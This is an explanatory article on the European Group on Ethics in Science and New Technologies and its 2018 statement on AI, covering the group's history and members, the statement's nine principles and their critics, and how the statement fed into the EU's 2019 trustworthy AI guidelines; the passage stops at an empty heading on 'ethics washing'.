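# The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and its 2018 statement on artificial intelligence

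## What is the European Group on Ethics, and who wrote the 2018 statement?

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) is an independent committee of up to 15 experts, mostly professors of ethics, law and medicine, that advises the European Commission on the ethics of science and technology. The Commission is the executive body of the European Union (EU). It proposes EU laws, which the European Parliament (elected by citizens) and the Council (ministers from the member states) then amend and adopt. The EGE has no vote on these laws, and the Commission may ignore its advice.

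On 9 March 2018 the group issued its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*, a 20-page text that proposes nine principles for artificial intelligence (AI) based on EU fundamental rights.

### From biotechnology to all of science

The group originated in industrial policy. In April 1991, when many citizens were uneasy about biotechnology, the Commission sent Parliament and the Council a paper on making the European industry competitive. As Tallacchini recounts in *From commitment to committees* (2009), the Commission considered testing new biotechnology for broad social benefit, in addition to the existing tests of safety, quality and efficacy. It rejected the idea because the uncertainty might drive investment elsewhere. Instead, it chose to treat ethics as a separate matter for advisers, and on 20 November 1991 it set up the Group of Advisers on the Ethical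 Implications of Biotechnology.

There were six advisers at first and nine from 1994. Much of their early work concerned a planned directive on patents for biotechnological inventions, which Parliament was contesting on ethical grounds. (A directive is an EU law that member states must carry over into national law.) According to *Mapping the role of official bioethics advice in the governance of biotechnologies* (2012), by Mohr, Busby and colleagues, two of the advisers' opinions influenced the directive and the terms on which it passed.

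On 16 December 1997 the Commission replaced the advisers with the EGE and widened the remit to every application of science and technology. CORDIS, the Commission's research news service, listed twelve members, seven of them from the old group, in *Commission creates new Group for ethics, science and new technologies*. It also named information technology among the new subjects, so the EGE's remit included computing twenty years before the group wrote about AI.

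The group's standing within the Commission has risen and fallen. From 2000, its secretariat was part of the President's own team of policy advisers. Science Business reported in *Work of EU science ethics advisory group to continue next year* (2015) that by October 2015 the group's money had run out and its mandate had three months left. The Commission then promised to appoint new members and move the group to its research department. Markus Frischhut, a professor of EU law at Innsbruck, wrote in 2021 that the move suited the group's subject matter but could also be seen as a downgrade.

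The group wrote the 2018 statement under Commission Decision (EU) 2016/835 of 25 May 2016, which gave it a five-year mandate. The Commission did not appoint the members until 30 March 2017, and they first met on 24 and 25 April. The statement followed less than a year later. In February 2021, the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021) renewed the mandate for an indefinite period, though Frischhut points out that a later Commission President can still change the decision in any direction.

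### How the group produces advice

Frischhut compared the 2016 and 2021 mandates article by article and found no substantial difference, so the 2021 rules are a fair guide to how the group worked in 2018.

Requests usually come from the Commission, which defines the question and sets a deadline. Parliament and the Council cannot make requests directly, but the Commission may pass on issues they consider ethically important. The EGE can also propose a topic through its chair, but the responsible Commission department has to agree. Frischhut thinks this requirement might amount to a veto, though it has perhaps caused little trouble so far.

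Candidates apply through a public call. A committee of three outsiders assesses the eligible candidates and makes a recommendation, the responsible commissioner makes a proposal, and the Commission President appoints the members. Terms lasted two and a half years under the 2016 mandate and now last up to three years, with a limit of three terms. Members serve in a personal capacity, representing neither a country nor an employer, and must disclose conflicts of interest. They are unpaid apart from travel and subsistence costs, and they elect their chair and deputies.

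For each text, one member acts as rapporteur, researching and drafting it on behalf of the group. The European Commission's 2021 *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* states that every member is expected to do this at least once, usually with co-rapporteurs. Officials in the research department provide the secretariat, which organises the meetings (at least six a year), drafts the minutes, and may invite outside experts or commission studies. The discussions are confidential. The group aims for consensus. If it can't reach one, it decides by simple majority, and a dissenting member may attach a signed minority opinion.

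The EGE gives advice mainly through opinions and statements. An opinion, the longer form, must review the state of the science, analyse the ethical issues thoroughly and end in recommendations. It goes to the Commission President, Parliament and the Council, and the Commission holds a public round table on it. The group had issued 32 opinions by March 2021, and it published one on the value of nature in June 2026. A statement, such as the 2018 text on AI, is shorter and is meant for occasions when an opinion would take too long, though the group may follow it with a full opinion later.

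Neither form binds the Commission. The EGE has no place in the procedures that produce EU law, and EUbusiness, a news service, describes the role of Commission expert groups in general as "purely advisory". According to the imprint of the 2018 statement, nobody should take it as the Commission's official position, although Commission staff helped to prepare it. Under Article 7 of the 1998 biotechnology directive, which is binding law, the EGE "evaluates all ethical aspects of biotechnology", but this task gives it no power to make decisions.

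The EGE's advice can still influence law. Mohr and colleagues traced the effects of two opinions on related subjects. When the Commission proposed a directive on human tissues and cells in 2002, it wrote that the proposal reflected the EGE's recommendations on tissue banking, and the final text contains the group's principle of voluntary, unpaid donation. The researchers found no trace in EU legislation of a later opinion on companies that store umbilical cord blood for paying parents. One member blamed the timing, because the group had deliberated for more than two and a half years and published only weeks before the directive took effect. The opinion's readers elsewhere included the national ethics councils of Austria and Sweden.

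### The Treaties and the Charter

The nine principles rest on two sets of legal texts, the EU Treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the EU Charter). The Treaties are agreements among the member states that create the EU's institutions and define their powers, and all other EU law depends on them. Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union lists the Union's founding values, including human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality and the rule of law. The Charter turns such values into specific rights, from the inviolability of human dignity to the protection of personal data. Article 6 of the Treaty on European Union gives the Charter the same legal rank as the Treaties. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. It is not addressed to companies that develop software, so Charter rights reach them mostly through legislation. An ethics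 committee that starts from these texts does not have to defend its basic values from scratch, because every member state has already accepted them.

### The members in 2018

The Commission chose the 15 members from more than 200 candidates, and all 15 adopted the statement. The posts below come from the Commission's announcement, which the research project RI-LINKS2UA republished as *Commission appoints new advisory group on ethics in science and new technologies* (2017).

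| Member | Post at appointment in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Christiane Woopen (chair) | Professor of ethics and theory of medicine, Cologne |
| Herman Nys (vice-chair) | Emeritus professor of medical law, KU Leuven |
| Siobhán O'Sullivan (vice-chair) | Lecturer in health care ethics and law, Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland |
| Jeroen van den Hoven (rapporteur) | Professor of ethics and technology, Delft |
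| Emmanuel Agius | Professor of philosophical and theological ethics, Malta |
| Anne Cambon-Thomsen | Emeritus research director, CNRS, in an epidemiology and public health unit in Toulouse |
| Ana Sofia Carvalho | Professor of bioethics, Catholic University of Portugal |
| Eugenijus Gefenas | Professor and director of the department of medical history and ethics, Vilnius |
| Julian Kinderlerer | Emeritus professor of intellectual property law, Cape Town |
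| Andreas Kurtz | Biologist, Charité hospital, Berlin |
| Jonathan Montgomery | Professor of health care law, University College London |
| Laura Palazzani | Professor of philosophy of law and biolaw, Lumsa University, Rome |
| Barbara Prainsack | Professor in global health and social medicine, King's College London |
| Carlos Maria Romeo Casabona | Professor of criminal law and director of a chair in law and the human genome, Basque Country |
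| Nils-Eric Sahlin | Professor of medical ethics, Lund |

Roughly half the group worked in ethics and a third in law. Twelve of the fifteen members held posts connected with health, bioethics or biology. No member held a post in computer science, and only van den Hoven held a chair in the ethics of technology. Five members had served on the previous EGE, including Kinderlerer, who was its president.

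Christiane Woopen took her medical degree in Bonn and worked in gynaecology and obstetrics before turning to bioethics. At Cologne she ran an interdisciplinary centre for the ethics, law, economics and social sciences of health. Her research covered reproductive medicine, neuroethics, ageing, genome editing and, increasingly, health in a digital society. She chaired the German Ethics Council, which advises Germany's government and parliament, from April 2012 to April 2016, according to the International Science Council's *Christiane Woopen*. She also sat on UNESCO's bioethics committee until the end of 2017. The EGE was the second official ethics council she chaired. When she took over, she told Stringfellow in *Sound advice* (2017) that the group wanted to promote "the interests of the European people in a value-based debate". In July 2018, four months after the statement, she became co-chair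 of Germany's Data Ethics Commission.

Jeroen van den Hoven founded the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* and was scientific director of the Delft Design for Values Institute. Designing for values means treating privacy, safety or fairness as requirements from the start of a system's design, because designers have already made the important choices by the time a finished product reaches an ethics review. His university, TU Delft, called him the statement's "sole rapporteur" in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It is reasonable to infer that he influenced the passages where the group asks which values should inform a design and who should weigh them when they conflict, though the group's discussions were confidential.

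### The dispute over the group's authority

Legal scholars and political scientists have asked for years, mostly in relation to biotechnology, why 15 appointed experts should advise on right and wrong for some 450 million people.

In *Ethical EU law?* (2008), Busby, Hervey and Mohr wrote that the EU wanted its biotechnology industry to grow, but citizens had not broadly agreed to that. They argued that the EGE helped to make up for this lack of agreement by supplying "authoritative normative endorsement" for laws and administrative acts that suited the industry. Yet the group had no firm basis in the Treaties or in the rules meant to keep EU decision-making accountable, so they called its constitutional status "at best 'grey'".

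Littoz-Monnet argued in *Ethics experts as an instrument of technocratic governance* (2015) that officials turn to such a group when democratic debate cannot settle a dispute over values but they still need to legitimise a decision. She studied EU funding for research on human embryonic stem cells in the early 2000s. Summarising her account in *Bioethical Expertise and Government*, Preston writes that the Commission sought the EGE's recommendations once the debate had reached a stalemate.

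She returned to the argument in a study of nanotechnology, *Ethics as a tool of value denial in the EU's governance* (2021). Commission officials wanted to promote the technology under existing law and feared a repeat of the public revolt against genetically modified food. The Commission President asked the EGE for an opinion on nanomedicine. One of the President's advisers told Littoz-Monnet that "we jumped the gun to incorporate public concerns first". In its 2007 opinion, the EGE recommended better testing and a network of ethicists but proposed no new regulatory structures. She concludes that consulting the group allowed the Commission to present a closed process as an open one.

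The interviews are good evidence of what officials wanted, but weaker evidence about the members, who may have reached their view of nanomedicine independently. Littoz-Monnet names AI as a more recent topic that officials have handed to ethicists, but she does not examine it. The EGE behaved differently on AI. In its 2018 statement, it called for public deliberation well beyond experts and asked the Commission to investigate whether AI required new regulation.

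Defenders of the group point first to its independence and pluralism. Members answer to no government or company, come from several disciplines and can dissent by name. In 2005 critics complained that some members were too close to the Catholic Church, and Frischhut sees the mandates' emphasis on serving in a personal capacity and in the public interest as a response. Defenders also point out that the group publishes its reasons. Capurro (2004), in *The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies*, written while he was a member, compared ethical advice to the preambles that Plato wanted in front of laws, to make the laws more understandable and acceptable to citizens. A critic would object to the word "acceptable", but citizens who can read the argument for a policy are better placed to reject it than those who see only the decision.

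The EGE's independence helps answer the suspicion that industry or governments steer its advice, but does little to address the complaint that some people are left out of its discussions. When Mohr and colleagues studied the cord blood opinion, the EGE refused their request to observe its procedures, so they had to rely on documents and eight interviews. They found that the group had heard professional bodies, clinicians and tissue bankers in private without consulting the public, and they judged that it had "largely failed" to make EU decisions more democratic. The EGE must now hold public round tables for its opinions, though its deliberations remain confidential. The 2018 statement has no minority opinion, so a reader cannot tell from the text whether members disagreed while preparing it.

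## What did the 2018 statement argue, and what are its nine principles?

The EGE's central claim was that only people can be autonomous and morally responsible, so people have to stay in control of machines that act on their own. The statement first describes the technology, then makes this claim and builds on it with nine principles and a set of requests to the Commission.

### Opaque systems in private hands

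The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies opened its statement with tasks machines were already doing without direct human control: talking to call-centre customers, trading stock in milliseconds, braking cars to prevent collisions, classifying people and imposing fines. The examples reflect AI as it stood in early 2018, when AlphaGo had beaten the world champion at the board game Go, AlphaZero had taught itself chess to champion level in four hours, and fully driverless cars were not yet on the market. The statement does not mention large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

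The group worried most about opacity. Programmers write the procedure a machine-learning system uses to learn, but not the steps it later takes to reach a result. The EGE thought it impossible to establish those steps, and added that the data a system learned from may no longer be available for inspection. Biases in the data then stay in the system unnoticed. "Impossible" was too strong if it meant that outsiders can find out nothing. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, describes how the news outlet ProPublica revealed that COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants in the United States, systematically gave racialised defendants higher risk scores than white ones.

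The EGE also warned that these capabilities were mostly proprietary and gathering largely in private hands, while companies and great powers invested enormous sums in more automation. It called the ethical response "a patchwork of disparate initiatives". Engineers' associations had issued guidance, hundreds of scientists and others had signed the 23 Asilomar principles, a forum in Montreal had drafted a declaration, and companies had written their own codes. Some countries had passed laws on self-driving cars, while others had done nothing. The EGE feared that uneven rules would invite "ethics shopping", in which developers move their work to places with lower standards. It also feared that a few regions, disciplines or companies would dominate the debate.

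### The argument from autonomy

The reasoning that carries the rest of the text takes up little more than a page. In the EGE's order, it runs:

1. Autonomy is the capacity to make laws for oneself, that is, to choose one's own norms, goals and purposes. It typically involves self-awareness and acting on reasons and values.
2. Only human beings have this capacity, so it is "somewhat of a misnomer" to call a machine autonomous.
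3. Because no machine is autonomous, no machine can have the moral standing of a person or inherit human dignity.
4. Human dignity requires that people can intervene in matters that concern them. It is therefore wrong to let machines manage people as if they were objects or data, even where this is technically possible.
5. Taking responsibility is part of being a person. Nobody can shift moral responsibility to a machine.

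The group put 'autonomous' in quotation marks throughout because of the second step.

### Can only people be autonomous?

The complaint about the word "autonomy" is well founded. According to the 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, philosophers use it in a strong sense, as the basis of responsibility and personhood, while roboticists use it in a weaker sense, in which a machine is more autonomous the less a human controls it. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports the distinction with etymology, since "autonomy" comes from the Greek for law and "automaton" from a root related to movement. Pilot results reported in *Limits of Autonomy* (Bryson, 2026) add a little experimental support. Making a robot's workings visible helped people understand it and led them to see it as less autonomous.

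But the EGE went further than the complaint requires, holding that no artefact could be autonomous in the strong sense, "however advanced and sophisticated". It gave no argument for this beyond the definition. Totschnig (2020) disputes the claim in *Fully Autonomous AI*. A self-driving car is not autonomous in the strong sense, because its designers have fixed its goal and it chooses only the means. Totschnig argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world might be different, because its understanding of its goal would change with its understanding of the world. If its makers told it to serve humanity, it would have to work out what that meant, and they could not predict its answer.

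Many writers on the long-term risks of AI hold the opposite view, that a rational agent that always pursues one goal will never choose an action that changes the goal, as Dennis (2020) summarises it in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*. If they are right, the EGE's conclusion holds for machines of that kind, though for a reason the group did not give. Segerdahl (2022), commenting on Totschnig, suspects that the whole discussion rests on projecting human self-images onto future machines. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) argues nearly the reverse of the EGE's case, that a machine autonomous in the strong sense would necessarily be ethical, so autonomy might be desirable in a superintelligent machine.

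These arguments show that the EGE used a definition to settle a question that remains open, though they don't show that anyone can build such a machine. The EGE's policy proposals required only the claim that no system in use in 2018 set its own laws, which few people would have denied.

### Does moral standing depend on autonomy?

The step from autonomy to dignity comes from Immanuel Kant. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (Rueda, Ausín and colleagues, 2025) explains that Kant derived dignity from human rationality and the capacity to give moral rules to oneself. A reader who accepts this derivation and agrees that machines lack that capacity should accept the EGE's conclusion about dignity.

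Other philosophers base moral standing on sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its 2026 revision of the same entry, distinguishes moral agents, who have obligations, from moral patients, to whom agents have obligations. Sentient animals are the typical patients, since people have obligations to them even though they cannot legislate for themselves. If the capacity to suffer is enough for moral standing, a machine that could suffer would have some too, even if it had never chosen a goal. The revised entry reports a trend towards the view that sentience is at least necessary for moral status. On that view, a machine that feels nothing has no moral standing. The EGE reaches the same conclusion, but on the grounds that the machine lacks autonomy.

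The EGE denied machines "the moral standing of the human person", which leaves room for a lesser standing, like an animal's. The statement does not discuss that possibility or mention sentience.

The statement also appears inconsistent about where dignity comes from. Under its first principle, the EGE defined dignity as "the inherent human state of being worthy of respect", a state that a newborn child has. Yet in the argument above, dignity appears to depend on self-legislation, which a newborn cannot do. If dignity comes with being human, the premise about autonomy is unnecessary. If it comes with self-legislation, some humans may lack it and a sufficiently capable machine might have it. Gordon and Mosakas, two philosophers whose work Rueda and colleagues summarise, accept that a machine might have dignity and argue that neither a being's material nor its origin settles whether it does.

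The EGE also mentioned a relational conception of dignity, based on people's dealings with one another. Some philosophers have used relational ideas in favour of robots, arguing that if people treat robots as having rights, it may be futile to ask whether robots really have them. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, also start from a relational account but reach a conclusion closer to the EGE's. They argue that current chatbots imitate human conversation but lack the moral and rational capacities that genuine respect between persons requires. This seems a better defence of the EGE's position on present systems than the EGE's own, because it depends on what those systems can do and not on a claim about every possible artefact.

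### Who is responsible when many people share control?

The EGE wrote that moral responsibility, "in whatever sense", cannot pass to a machine. That is too sweeping, because the group lists causality as one of those senses, and a machine can cause harm. The claim is more plausible for the other senses, such as the duty to explain oneself, the duty to pay damages, and praise and blame.

Even then, the argument rules out only one candidate for responsibility. The 2020 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the EGE for a broad consensus that accountability, liability and the rule of law must be upheld as new technology arrives, but points out that the difficulty is allocating responsibility. With an ordinary car, the maker is responsible for technical safety, the driver for driving, the mechanic for maintenance and the public authorities for the roads. AI adds designers and developers,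 possibly none of whom foresaw what the system did.

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow suggested that when an autonomous weapon kills, there may be a "responsibility gap", in which neither a human nor the machine is responsible. The EGE's argument does not close such a gap, because it rules out holding the machine responsible without showing that a human had enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies to Sparrow. Some philosophers want to design systems so that a human always keeps enough control. Simpson and Müller question the assumption that somebody must be responsible for every event, and ask instead how to distribute the risk. Others doubt that AI creates real gaps.

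The EGE asked whether "shared responsibility" between humans and machines made sense, and whether people would end up as moral "crumple zones", placed in a system only to absorb liability. It left both questions open and called on governments to clarify who is liable. A 2017 German transport ministry report had taken a more definite position, stating that automated driving shifts accountability from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the bodies that make infrastructure, policy and legal decisions.

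### Meaningful human control

The EGE's answer to the problem of responsibility was meaningful human control. The campaign group Article 36 had promoted the idea for weapons, and the EGE extended it to 'autonomous' systems in general. It argued that people, "and not computers and their algorithms", should ultimately remain in control and so be morally responsible. According to the EGE, most of the states at the United Nations weapons talks in Geneva had endorsed the principle.

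It is hard to say when human control is "meaningful". A person who has two seconds to approve a target, or who approves hundreds of automated decisions a day, is present but may not control anything. The EGE did not define the term, but wrote that attention now had to turn to what such control means and how to institute it. Its rapporteur, van den Hoven, discussed the question that year in a paper with Filippo Santoni de Sio.

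Koulu's more basic objection is that EU policy documents on AI do not reflect research on how people work with machines, which has long shown the shortcomings of human control over automation. If lawmakers have false beliefs about what human overseers can do, the people subject to automated decisions may get little protection. The same objection applies to the EGE, which treated human control as the basis of responsibility without asking when people are able to exercise it. Nonetheless, an article in Verfassungsblog (2025) describes keeping a human in the loop as the primary safeguard against the risks of automation in EU data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. In warfare, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, humans are officially still always in the loop, but AI that identifies targets reduces what they contribute.

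### The complaint about trolley problems

In a trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. In public debate about self-driving cars, people had used this kind of problem to ask whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid a fatal accident. The EGE objected that this invites "a calculating approach" and leaves out the more important questions: which earlier design decisions led to the dilemma, which values should inform the design, and who should weigh those values when they conflict. The group also questioned using surveys of how people decide in trolley cases to guide the programming of vehicles.

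The 2020 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy largely agrees. Philosophers devised these cases, which assume perfect knowledge and a fixed set of options, to examine moral intuitions, and it is doubtful that a real car will ever face one. Speeding, risky overtaking and driving too close are far more common problems, and traffic law already covers most of them. The 2026 revision more cautiously reports that the relevance of trolley problems to self-driving cars is still debated. The EGE's complaint does not depend on the outcome of that debate, because even if cars sometimes face such choices, decisions about speed, sensors and where to permit the cars come earlier and affect many more people.

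### The nine principles

The EGE called its list "ethical principles and democratic prerequisites". The list rests partly on the Charter, but the group did not cite a Charter article for any principle.

| Principle | What the EGE asked for |
|---|---|
| Human dignity | Limit how algorithms classify people, especially without their knowledge, and set legal limits on passing machines off as human. |
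| Autonomy | Let people choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions to a system. Make systems transparent and predictable enough for users to intervene or stop them. |
| Responsibility | Develop and use systems only for the global social and environmental good, as democratic deliberation determines it. Take precautions against misuse, and do not secretly reduce people's options. |
| Justice, equity and solidarity | Prevent bias in data sets, or detect, report and neutralise it as early as possible. Share benefits fairly within and between societies, and train disadvantaged groups. |
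| Democracy | Decide the main questions of regulation through public debate, inform citizens about the technology, and protect political decisions and free expression from interference. |
| Rule of law and accountability | Guarantee redress and a fair trial, clarify who is liable for damage, and set up ways to mitigate harm. |
| Security, safety, bodily and mental integrity | Test systems strictly before release for safety to users and surroundings, for reliability and resistance to hacking, and for emotional safety. Pay special attention to vulnerable people and to military uses. |
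| Data protection and privacy | Obey data protection law, use personal data only with informed consent, and keep people free from surveillance and from technologies that influence their development and opinions. |
| Sustainability | Protect the basic conditions for life on Earth and a good environment for future generations, and give environmental protection priority. |

The third principle, responsibility, is mostly about the purposes AI should serve and the need for precaution, although the EGE had earlier discussed responsibility as a matter of who answers for harm. The statement covers liability under the rule of law.

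Some of the demands are more specific than they look. Under the principle of solidarity, the group warned that detailed data on individuals could undermine mutual assistance such as social insurance and health care. If an insurer can predict who will fall ill, healthy people have less reason to share the cost. The demand for informed consent to data use is stricter than EU law, which also allows organisations to process personal data on other grounds, such as a contract or a legal duty.

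Under privacy, the EGE raised two possible new rights: a right to meaningful human contact, and a right "to not be profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged". It wrote only that consideration might be given to an ongoing debate about them. The first might protect elderly people in care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the risk of care robots is the absence of human care, because institutions may need fewer carers. The second would cover nudges, which change people's surroundings to influence their choices but are easy to avoid, such as putting the healthy option first on a menu. This right is much harder to apply. Teachers measure pupils and doctors analyse patients, so it would need exceptions, and the EGE suggested none.

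### What the EGE asked of the Commission

The EGE asked the Commission to do three things. It should launch and support a wide public deliberation on the ethics of AI, open to people with different expertise and values, that would bring the scattered initiatives together. It should investigate which existing laws could deal with the problems and whether new ones were necessary. It should also begin work towards a common, internationally recognised ethical and legal framework for designing, producing, using and governing these systems. The EGE intended its principles to guide reflection on both binding law and voluntary guidelines. On the day the statement was published, the European Commission (2018) announced that it would draft ethical guidelines building on it.

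### A list without priorities

The main weakness of the nine principles is that they offer no way to resolve conflicts among them. The EGE did not rank them or set tests that a developer or court could use to tell whether a system complies.

The principles quickly come into conflict in practice. To find out whether a hiring program disadvantages an ethnic minority, a company needs to know applicants' ethnicity. Under the principle of justice, the company should detect any bias, but under the principle of privacy, it may not use the data of anyone who has not consented. Openness about how a system works helps users control it, but can also help hackers. The EGE had criticised the trolley debate for neglecting how designers should weigh conflicting values, and who should do so, but it did not answer those questions in its own list. It came closest when it left the choice of goals to democratic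 deliberation.

The meaning of dignity, the first principle and an obvious candidate for a tiebreaker, is contested. Rueda and colleagues note that people have invoked it both for and against care robots, and that it often stands in for more concrete concerns such as equality or avoiding harm. They also find it odd to say that AI threatens a dignity that is by definition inviolable. They suggest that critics, read more charitably, mean that someone is treated as if they had no dignity. Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025), in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, reply that making the concept precise enough is neither difficult nor onerous. Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley (2025), who studied the EU's use of the concept in *Digital Dignity*, consider it ambiguous but powerful. The EGE avoided the worst of this criticism by defining dignity and giving examples of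 what it rules out, but those examples do not settle how far an algorithm may go in classifying people who know they are being classified.

The EGE presented the list only as "a first step" towards ethical guidelines, so its lack of detail is easier to excuse. A text this short could not have included technical tests for cars, weapons and trading software. The 2020 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy called the text "a promising outline" of a field that had few established issues. Philosophers still disagree about the value of such lists. The entry's 2026 revision cites one critic who considers AI principles meaningless and toothless, and others who see them as work in progress that engineers and lawmakers can make more exact.

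The second view fits the EGE's intentions better, but a first step should also make the next one easier. The group could have worked through a single conflict, such as that between detecting bias and protecting privacy, to show later drafters how to weigh its principles. Instead, it left that work to a public deliberation it had no power to organise.

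## How did the statement shape the trustworthy AI guidelines?

On the day the EGE's statement appeared, the European Commission named it as a starting point for its AI guidelines. The experts who wrote the guidelines cited the statement and kept much of its content, but they took their list of principles mostly from another project.

### From the call for experts to the first meeting

On 9 March 2018 the European Commission invited applications for an expert group on AI. The group was to draft ethical guidelines by the end of the year, based on the EU's fundamental rights and "building on today's statement" by the EGE. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, said the statement "lays the groundwork for our reply" to the question of what kind of society Europeans want to live in, according to the press release in Wired-Gov's *EU kicks off work on marrying cutting-edge technology & ethical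 standards*.

The Commission had evidently planned the two together, since its staff had helped prepare the statement. The call is good evidence that officials wanted continuity, but it doesn't show that the EGE's arguments had persuaded anyone. Under the mandate in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the experts also had to build on the work of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights.

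In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG). They came from universities, companies, consumer organisations, other campaign groups and trade unions. They first met in Brussels on 27 June, and the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) list Jeroen van den Hoven, the statement's rapporteur, as the EGE's representative. The agenda, the European Commission's *High Level Expert Group on AI* (2018), gave him only part of a ten-minute slot. The experts then split into four groups for an hour and a half to choose priorities for the guidelines, using notes that already listed possible topics.

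According to the minutes, experts stressed the need to keep AI under human control, which was also the EGE's main theme. They also agreed that the guidelines should focus on what was unique to AI rather than repeat existing rights. This departed from the EGE, whose principles of privacy and the rule of law largely restated rights Europeans already had.

*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives the clearest first-hand account of the statement's role. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the AI HLEG for the Commission. She calls the statement the group's first theoretical input and writes that the members built on it throughout their work. She does not identify the passages they used, so the rest of the evidence has to come from the drafts of the guidelines.

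### Five principles from medical ethics

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. The group mentioned the EGE's nine principles but adopted five others: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. It credited all five to AI4People, a project chaired by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. Four of the thirteen people who wrote the project's paper, Floridi, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi, also sat on the AI HLEG.

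AI4People had set out to reduce the growing number of AI principles to a short list. In *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six documents: the EGE statement, the Asilomar principles, the Montreal declaration, a report by the engineers' association IEEE, a House of Lords report, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an alliance of companies, academics and civil society organisations. They found that most of the principles in these documents fitted under the four that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had proposed for medicine: help patients, avoid harming them, respect their decisions and treat them fairly. They added a fifth, explicability, which combines being able to understand how a system works with knowing who is accountable for it.

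The two texts give different totals for the principles AI4People condensed. Floridi and colleagues counted 47, while the AI HLEG wrote that the project had surveyed the EGE's nine principles and 36 others, or 45 in all. The higher figure is correct by the project's own method, which left out five Asilomar principles about research and five of the Partnership's eight tenets. That leaves 18 principles from Asilomar, nine from the EGE, seven from Montreal, five each from the IEEE and the Lords, and three from the Partnership.

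When Floridi and colleagues condensed the EGE's list, they placed human dignity and sustainability under beneficence. This weakened dignity, which the EGE had used mainly to set limits, for example on how far algorithms may classify people. A limit loses force under a heading about doing good, because people routinely weigh one good against another. The medical framework reached the Guidelines through AI4People rather than the EGE, even though most of the EGE's members came from health, bioethics or biology.

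The EGE's objection to calling machines autonomous had less influence than its principles. In the draft, the AI HLEG made "Governance of AI Autonomy" one of ten requirements and sorted machines into five levels of autonomy. In a footnote, it raised the possibility that conscious machines might one day suffer and need rights, a possibility the EGE had not discussed. The AI HLEG's members could not agree on whether to include such long-term concerns and asked the public for advice.

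### What changed by April 2019

More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft over six weeks. Smuha reports that many thought the draft confused ethics with law, so a small legal task force reviewed the text. The draft had defined trustworthy AI as having an ethical purpose and technical robustness. In the final text of 8 April 2019, the AI HLEG required trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, so that nobody could read ethical behaviour as a substitute for obeying the law.

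The final Guidelines have four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Beneficence was dropped as a principle. Smuha lists it among the expert group's most controversial points, and adds that members' disagreements on such points often did not follow their professional interests. The experts also moved AI4People to a footnote and wrote in the main text that they were building on the EGE's work. This gave the EGE more credit than the list justifies, since the four principles are recognisably AI4People's five, with one removed and two renamed.

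The experts derived seven requirements from the principles. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises them as human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Most of the EGE's content appears in these requirements.

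| EGE principle, 2018 | What happened to it | Where it is in the 2019 Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Merged | One of the rights beneath the four principles, and part of prevention of harm |
| Autonomy | Kept | Respect for human autonomy, with human agency and oversight as a requirement |
| Responsibility | Split and moved down | Robustness, societal well-being and accountability. The demand that democratic deliberation set AI's goals is lost. |
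| Justice, equity and solidarity | Merged | Fairness. The warning about social insurance is lost. |
| Democracy | Moved down | Part of societal and environmental well-being |
| Rule of law and accountability | Split and moved down | The "lawful" component of trustworthy AI, and the accountability requirement |
| Security, safety, bodily and mental integrity | Merged | Prevention of harm, with technical robustness and safety as a requirement |
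| Data protection and privacy | Moved down | Privacy and data governance. The proposed right not to be profiled or nudged is lost. |
| Sustainability | Moved down | Part of societal and environmental well-being, without the priority the EGE gave it |

All the EGE's principles survived at least in part. The main loss was the EGE's political aim of having citizens debate what AI is for, which is not something a company can organise. The AI HLEG wrote for people who build and use AI systems and needed instructions they could follow, such as checking data for bias.

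The Guidelines also improved on the statement by including advice on what to do when principles conflict, which the EGE had not given. The AI HLEG's draft named the conflict between correcting bias and protecting privacy, and commenters asked for more guidance on such cases. According to Smuha, the experts added a section on trade-offs, in which they held that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that nobody should proceed with a system in a form that allows no ethically acceptable trade-off. They did not rank the other principles, but they did set a requirement that a developer can fail to meet.

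The third chapter of the Guidelines is a list of questions for developers, which the EGE statement lacked. Organisations tried out the list until December 2019, and the High-Level Expert Group published a revised version in July 2020.

### Was it "ethics washing"?

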